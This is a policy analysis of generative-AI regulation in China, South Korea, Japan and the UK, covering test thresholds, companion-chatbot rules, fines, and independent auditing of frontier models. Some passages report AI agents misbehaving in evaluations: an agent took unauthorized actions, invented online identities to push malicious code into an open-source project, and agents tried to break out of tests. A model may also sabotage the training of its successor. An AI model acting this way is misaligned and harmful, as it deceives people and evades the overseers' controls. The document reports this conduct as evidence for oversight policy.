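The current benchmark is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

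| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
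| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company first samples each data source. If 60 of 1,000 posts sampled from a web forum are bad (6%), the company may not collect anything from that forum. It samples each accepted source again after collection, then filters all the data before training. If an assessor reads 4,000 texts in the final manual check, no more than 160 may be bad.

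The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values," including subversion, separatism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two are seriously inaccurate answers and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

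To test the model's answers, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes.

The 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers out of 1,000, but the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the rate of bad answers in ordinary use should be much lower. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. For filtering and spot checks, the company keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week.

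The refusal tests use two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One covers the 17 political and discrimination risks, and the model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions drawn from it. The other covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs," as well as gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 15 of 300. Without the second bank, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions the Communist Party. But the second test counts only refusals, so a chatbot that recites the official version of history does as well as one that gives a full answer.

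This test is much more definite than anything in the EU AI Act. It is also fairer to developers than the NSA's classified tests, because the Hangzhou company can read the pass marks before training a model.

The assessment's main weakness is that the company writes its own questions. A score of 92% on easy questions may be worse than 88% on hard ones, and the CAC cannot compare two companies' scores unless it examines both question banks or tests both models with its own questions. In a note to its translation, CSET also doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. The standard requires the company to assess the model again after an important update, but the company can do this in-house.

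### One procedure for politics and safety

The test of answers gives a single percentage for all 31 risks, which can hide a serious fault. If the company's 2,000 questions include only the minimum of 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model could reveal personal information in all ten and still score 99%.

Political faults are harder to hide than privacy or copyright faults. At least 400 questions must cover the eight risks in the first group, so about 200 would be in the sample. The refusal test then covers the same subjects again with a stricter pass mark, but it does not cover privacy or copyright.

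TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, wrote the 2024 version. CSET's introduction to it notes that bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognized internationally as risks, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its tightly censored internet. The filing procedure gives a single verdict covering both kinds of risk, so a chatbot could fail because it accurately describes an event that officials think damages the national image. A completed filing therefore reveals little about whether a service would satisfy a European regulator, and the 1,245 filings do not measure how much safety testing China does.

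The duty to report users likewise applies both to those who ask a chatbot for help with a bomb and to those who ask for help with a pamphlet against the government.

Other countries could still adopt the test's format without its political content. Published pass marks and fixed sample sizes would be useful for testing recruitment tools in the EU. The test also penalizes models that refuse too often, which few regulators elsewhere do.

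### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

Since September 1, 2025, the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 has governed how companies label AI-generated content. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, says the standard specifies both visible labels and information hidden in the file. This goes further than the EU's rules on visible labels. But a screenshot can remove the hidden information and anyone can crop a visible label out of a picture, so the rule will work best on people who don't intend to deceive.

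The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, raises fines and extends the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Its new Article 20 is the law's first on AI. The article commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so it reads more like industrial policy than regulation. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as a shift away from a single comprehensive AI law, which had stalled.

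The higher fines matter more, because the Interim Measures rely on this law for penalties. China Daily reports fines of 500,000 to 10 million yuan (about $70,000 to $1.4 million) for operators of critical information infrastructure whose security failures have serious consequences. This category would include a power company, but not every chatbot provider.

### Companion chatbots

China's newest rules concern AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as customer service, work assistants and education.

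A provider may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. The provider must take steps to identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. For adults as well as minors, the service must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, let users leave easily, and avoid making them emotionally dependent. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

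Officials had some reason to worry about children. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, cited in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), found that over 20% "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people.

These rules also require the provider to send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before it opens the service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must verify that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. This is efficient because a handful of stores can block apps from thousands of small developers whom the CAC might never find.

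The largest companies reacted before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would switch off custom agents in Doubao and Qwen, and Tencent had removed a similar feature from Yuanbao in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Users protested because they were losing their chat histories. Doubao users had until October 15 to view their data in the app.

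The agents on Doubao and Qwen included assistants and tutors as well as companions, so the companies withdrew products that the rules probably did not cover. They may have had little choice, because a user can start confiding in a homework tutor within a few conversations. Companion services were slowly returning by the end of October, but only one of the 133 services filed in September and October offered human-like interaction.

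### What happens to companies that break the rules?

The fines are small. Under the companion rules, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Even the maximum under California's SB 53 is more than thirty times as high.

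Officials have more effective tools than the fine. They can summon a company's legal representative for an interview, stop the company from registering new users, or order it to close the service. App stores can remove the app. These measures threaten a company that depends on daily users far more than the fine does, which helps to explain why the companies behind Doubao and Qwen acted before they knew how strictly the CAC would apply the rules.

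Much of the enforcement happens through campaigns, in which an agency concentrates on one kind of violation for a limited period. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator began one against videos altered with AI, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊（2026.01.01-2026.01.31）* (2026). The next issue, *人工智能月刊（2026.02.01-2026.02.28）* (2026), lists a CAC crackdown on false information without AI labels and five unfair-competition cases that the market regulator published as examples. Campaigns can remove a lot of material quickly and show companies what officials care about that month, but they are a poor way to find out whether a provider tests its models properly all year.

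Criminal law is the harshest tool. In January an appeal court heard what the January digest calls the first case in China in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over obscene content. A prison sentence for the people who run a service deters far more than a fine of 200,000 yuan. No other regime in this comparison has yet gone that far under its AI rules, though the Chinese case also rests on general criminal law.

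### Severe risks from capable models

The standard's 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Some dangerous answers would fall under broader headings, such as endangering national security or promoting terrorism. A careful company could also add questions about nerve agents to its question bank, but the standard does not require it to. A refusal test also does not measure how well a model can hack.

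The standard does include some ordinary security work. Companies must audit their code, look for backdoors, monitor for attacks on the model and separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers. These measures protect the model from outsiders but are not designed to contain an agent that tries to break out during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

The Interim Measures also leave a gap by exempting research and internal use. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into another company's servers before the laboratory had offered the model to the public, the measures would not require a report, though other cybersecurity rules might. A Chinese supermarket that used a language model only to rank job applicants would probably not need a filing, even though the tool could discriminate against thousands of people and is classified as high-risk in the EU.

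Newer rules on ethics reviews may apply earlier, during research. According to Latham & Watkins, regulators issued them in March 2026, and they require organizations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk activities also need an expert review, but the firm mentions only those that affect people's behavior, emotions or health, so a laboratory training a model with unusual hacking skills might not need one.

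Open-weight models fit the Chinese system badly because it regulates services offered to the public, and a company that only publishes its model's parameters does not clearly provide one. A company that offers a public chatbot built on the model must file the chatbot, whether it developed the model or downloaded a copy. Someone who runs the model privately, or outside China, needs no filing.

The standard has rules for models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. Providers must activate these models through official channels, install a filter and send security updates when the device goes online. These rules can work for a phone maker that controls its software, but not for an open-weight model, whose users can delete the filter and never connect to the provider again.

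## What do South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require?

South Korea requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of sensitive uses and check their largest models for safety. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government has generally put off imposing fines. Japan's AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government and includes no fines. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so it relies on existing regulators and on developers who volunteer their models for testing.

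### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. According to Cooley, it covers domestic and foreign companies that develop AI or offer products built on it. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act.

*High-impact AI* can significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* lists credit evaluation and loan screening among the covered uses, and the employment law firm Littler warns employers that workplace decisions can count too. The recruitment tool would therefore very likely be high-impact. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the tool's provider can decide this itself or ask the government. A provider of a high-impact system must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, put people in charge of oversight, and keep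 records. For effects on fundamental rights, the act requires only that the provider try to assess them.

Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and clearly label output that people could mistake for real.

Article 32 sets separate safety duties for the largest models, using the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as California. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models began in August 2025 and California's began three weeks before Korea's, although Korean officials called theirs a world first, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both sets of Korean rules, for instance if a frontier developer sells a hiring product built on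 its own model.

A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it has global annual revenue of 1 trillion won ($681 million), Korean sales of 10 billion won ($6.9 million), or a million daily users in the country, according to Littler. The US government's International Trade Administration notes that the requirement may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. The rule is useful because it gives the ministry someone to contact about a service run from abroad.

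### A small fine, and a year without it

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,400. For a company that barely meets the revenue test for a local representative, that is 0.003% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a model provider of that size is 3%, a thousand times as much. Because South Korea's limit is fixed, the fine is also a greater burden on startups, which pose the least danger, than on large companies such as OpenAI.

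AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives four grounds for a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and ignoring a corrective order. Careless risk management is not one of them, so a developer with a poor safety assessment would apparently be fined only if it also ignored an order to improve the assessment. The ministry can also suspend a service it considers a safety threat. Losing every Korean user for a week would hurt the developer of a popular chatbot far more than the fine, but the penalty for defying a suspension order is the same 30 million won.

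The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least one year, so it is not expected to impose ordinary fines before January 22, 2027. AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still investigate companies and issue orders during this period, while the International Trade Administration says it will generally defer investigations except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Both are probably right, because the ministry still has these powers but has chosen to use them sparingly.

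The ministry has spent the first year mostly giving advice. It opened a help desk through a software industry association and published guidelines on subjects such as impact assessments and the safety of advanced AI. In August it added national ethics principles, which have no legal force. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reported that experts described them as a broad declaration of values. In October, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised the Korean approach as a model for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). AWS sells AI services to the companies that the act covers, so its approval is weak evidence that the public is safer.

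Starting with advice is reasonable, since small companies can't follow rules they don't understand. But the ministry was wrong to defer investigations along with fines. It could have inspected companies all year without punishing anyone, and it would now know which duties they were failing to meet.

### Japan replaces fines with publicity

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to encourage AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that the government wants to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country" and was worried about low investment and slow adoption. The government deliberately avoided strict rules and penalties that might discourage companies.

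Under the act, companies that use AI in their business should try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and they should cooperate with government measures. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) calls these responsibilities non-binding because a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

Japan's government can still put pressure on a company. It can collect information, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and issue guidance and advice, according to an official outline published by Japanese Law Translation. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that under Article 16 the government can also publish its findings and, if necessary, name the company. A team of academics appointed by the prime minister supplies expertise, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*.

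If a Tokyo company sold an image editor that undresses people in photographs, the Japanese government could investigate, advise the company to add filters, and name it publicly if it refused. The EU can now fine such a company or take the editor off the market, but Japanese officials would need a law other than the AI Promotion Act to do so.

Guidelines dated December 19, 2025 set out what the government expects of companies. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes them as voluntary and risk-based. A company that follows them has a good answer if officials question it.

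Publicity should work well on a firm that sells software to banks and ministries, because its customers will read the announcement, but it will work badly on an anonymous developer. Naming an undressing app might even bring it new users. The government also needs a company's cooperation to establish what went wrong, and companies with something to hide are the most likely to refuse. Japan's act does provide for a review and for further measures if necessary.

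### Britain's existing regulators

British government policy is for existing regulators to supervise most AI systems "at the point of use," according to a September 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, if a supermarket uses a recruitment tool that discriminates, equality and data protection law already apply. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act on some AI-generated content under the Online Safety Act.

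Supporters of this policy think a regulator that knows hospitals or banks will judge AI in them better than a new agency would. In a debate on June 4, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation.

On September 14, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, even though those organizations often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British regulators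 have no power to test an AI system before release or to block one that is too dangerous.

The bill the committee wants would sort AI by risk, ban some uses, and require everyone in the supply chain to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to human rights. This resembles the EU's AI Act, but the committee also wants some high-risk systems to need prior approval, whereas the EU lets the provider of a recruitment tool assess its own compliance. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The government missed the mid-November deadline to reply.

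### Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute

Britain addresses the risks of frontier models mainly through AISI, which the government founded in 2023. AISI evaluates models and works with developers to fix weaknesses, in some cases before release. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI early access to their recent core models (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

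AISI's tests can produce valuable results. Over four days in July, it ran 122 cybersecurity tests, and agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of them. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no actual harm.

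AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable, so these figures don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's tests reached real people, which shows that the evaluator needs good containment too.

South Korea's fines and Japan's publicity would not have produced this evidence, and AISI got it without a statute.

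### Can Britain rely on voluntary access?

Speed is one advantage of the voluntary approach. AISI has existed since 2023, while the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand access to models only in August 2026. Another is cooperation, because engineers may speak more openly to a partner than to an official who could fine their employer. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its trusted status. Informal arrangements are also easier to change than laws. The EU had to amend its main AI law to postpone its high-risk rules, whereas AISI can redesign a test as soon as a new kind of model appears.

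However, a developer that volunteers access can also withdraw it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that any action will follow when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Computer Weekly reported that MPs in a 2024 inquiry were already concerned by suggestions that AISI could not get unreleased models, despite the companies' promises.

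Access seems to have improved since then, but a laboratory can still skip the test, and it has the most reason to do so when it is behind schedule or expects an embarrassing result. If AISI does test a model and finds a serious danger, it can only advise the company not to release it.

Another government can also cut off access. The June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were broad enough to cover British government testers, even if Anthropic was willing to help them. The next month, a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could cut off British access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

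A British law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. Most developers would probably accept that to keep their British customers, but Parliament could not make Anthropic break American export law.

Even so, there is a strong case for a short statute, which could require developers to provide access and report incidents, and give a separate regulator the power to stop a release. AISI could then remain a technical partner that doesn't punish anyone, which would answer much of the Tony Blair Institute's concern. An earlier British government response, summarized in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, similarly promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a legal basis for AISI. Ministers have yet to deliver either. In a letter of September 23, Narayan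 (2026) said only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration."

### Burnham's statement and the plan for international principles

Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded much more urgent on November 30, when he told a committee of MPs that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. He quoted a letter in which AISI said that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them." The institute also said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

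*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that Burnham proposed. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and Burnham suggested that these experts could be based inside the laboratories (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

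Britain hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the government has added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defenses. A dedicated AI law would come only after an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

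Starting abroad makes sense because most leading developers are American or Chinese and a British rule has limited reach. But the United States would have to agree, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence" (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). The British government may not have settled its own position. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

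The UK could require AI developers to report incidents without waiting for the G20. The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, so a hospital would have to tell the authorities if an AI agent broke into its systems. The government's description of the bill mentions no such requirement for the agent's developer. Burnham will have trouble persuading other countries to adopt a reporting duty for developers that the UK lacks.

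## Who audits the models, and how much can an audit show?

No American or European law yet in force requires an independent audit of a frontier model, so auditors mostly work by invitation and see what companies like Anthropic and OpenAI agree to show them. They have still found errors that nobody could have found from the companies' public reports, but it is much harder for an audit to show that a model is safe.

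### Four checks that people call audits

People use the word "audit" for at least four different checks, and passing one says little about the others.

| Check | What the auditor asks | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework audit | Did the company do what its safety framework promises? | Whether the promises were strict enough |
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Dangers the testers did not look for or could not bring out |
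| Bias audit | Does the system select some groups less often than others? | Whether it chooses well, or harms people in other ways |
| Management certification | Does the company have sound procedures and follow them? | How the product behaves |

A framework audit depends on the framework's wording. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping promised safeguards, the company replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. An auditor would have had to decide what the wording required before judging whether OpenAI had complied.

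Model evaluations are often not audits in the strict sense, because there is no agreed passing score. Management certification does have an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers the company's procedures. The software firm with the recruitment tool could earn a certificate for its testing procedure and still sell a tool that marks down mothers.

### Where the law requires an outsider

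Among the state frontier laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit, starting in January 2028. New York's RAISE Act does not require one. California dropped the audits proposed for SB 1047, and SB 53 instead requires disclosures about outside evaluators. California will require independent testing if its legislature adopts Newsom's November recommendations.

The EU's AI Act does not require companies to involve outside evaluators when they assess a systemic-risk model. The Code of Practice does, with two exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one it has already assessed. It can also do without them if it started looking early, for instance with a public call, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

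The second exception is understandable while evaluators are so scarce. But it also rewards a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms it offered.

The EU lets providers of most high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, carry out their own conformity assessments. The US government's testing of frontier models is officially voluntary. New York City, by contrast, has required independent bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

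### What each level of access reveals

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot through its public interface, which is enough to find many biased or dangerous answers. For example, a researcher could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the company would have trouble preventing this. But if the chatbot refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to write one or a filter blocked the request.

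The software around the model matters too. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warns that testing only the model may miss what an agent can do. A weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one.

Deeper access can include early versions of the model, versions without filters, the parameters, and the raw *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, long autonomous tasks, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Raw reasoning is particularly useful because it can mention the possibility of a test even when the answer does not.

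Even so, an outsider who arrives shortly before release has missed most of the model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, where it could, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to a warning, neither of which is part of the model. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

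An auditor with access to internal documents and staff can check the company's reasoning. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it also used evidence from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had supplied passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

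Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

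The next risk report had a more important discrepancy between its public and private versions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the claim was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

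In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Testing through the public interface could not have revealed this.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company, ideally with the same access as its employees. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, after the agent incidents. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

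On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
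|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
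| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That work could make the models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an independent audit.

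Sam Altman promised "employee-like access," but OpenAI has not yet provided it. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

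Those two also seem to face some restrictions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who believes that managers ignored a warning about an escaped agent would therefore have to raise it with the company's knowledge, which would lead many to keep quiet.

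OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce is planning a broader assessment with OpenAI for early 2027, so the current terms may improve.

The best feature of the OpenAI agreements is that evaluators can disclose the limits of their work, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. Transluce will publish which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the full version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

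Redactions to a published audit may be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave the public very little means of checking METR's conclusions.

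An outside assessment can be published without heavy redaction. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise on the risks from AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Can an evaluator be independent of its client?

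Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, fits that rule less clearly.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people running its evaluation business may worry more about that loss.

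Anthropic concedes that money from a common pool or governments would be better, and says it is paying because neither exists. It has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the money and staff behind the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of these evaluators, and that people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

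Bak-Coleman's test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. METR has a problem under that test because of its ties to the industry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for accountants.

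METR's published work is the best evidence that its social ties to Anthropic do not lead it to flatter the company. METR reported that Anthropic miscounted its own survey and that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. Social ties might still influence which questions METR asks, and readers cannot see how it chooses them.

Gyges's other, stronger objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner after a critical report. An evaluator without that protection has a reason to be tactful even if it accepts no payment.

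### What New York City learned from auditing hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most closely studied attempt to make companies hire independent auditors for AI. It covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer using such a tool must have had it audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates in the city about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

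The main calculation is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the recruitment tool puts 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women on the shortlist. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.7. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median. The law requires these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

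For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of several hundred employers, as a job applicant would, for the audits and notices the law requires. The students found them on very few of the sites.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tool because managers still made the final choice. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

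The city had the power to investigate, but the New York State Comptroller later criticized its enforcement. The responsible agency had relied heavily on complaints, which is a poor method when the typical victim does not know that a tool rejected her.

A public register would have solved much of this. If employers had to list every automated hiring tool they used and state whether they were claiming an exemption, the students could have compared the list with the published audits. The EU has kept such entries for providers that exempt their own systems, but most private employers do not have to register their use of a tool.

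Frontier developers are so few that a regulator could easily find them, but auditing their models is difficult. A bias auditor calculates a ratio, but there is no such formula for determining whether a model would escape from a test.

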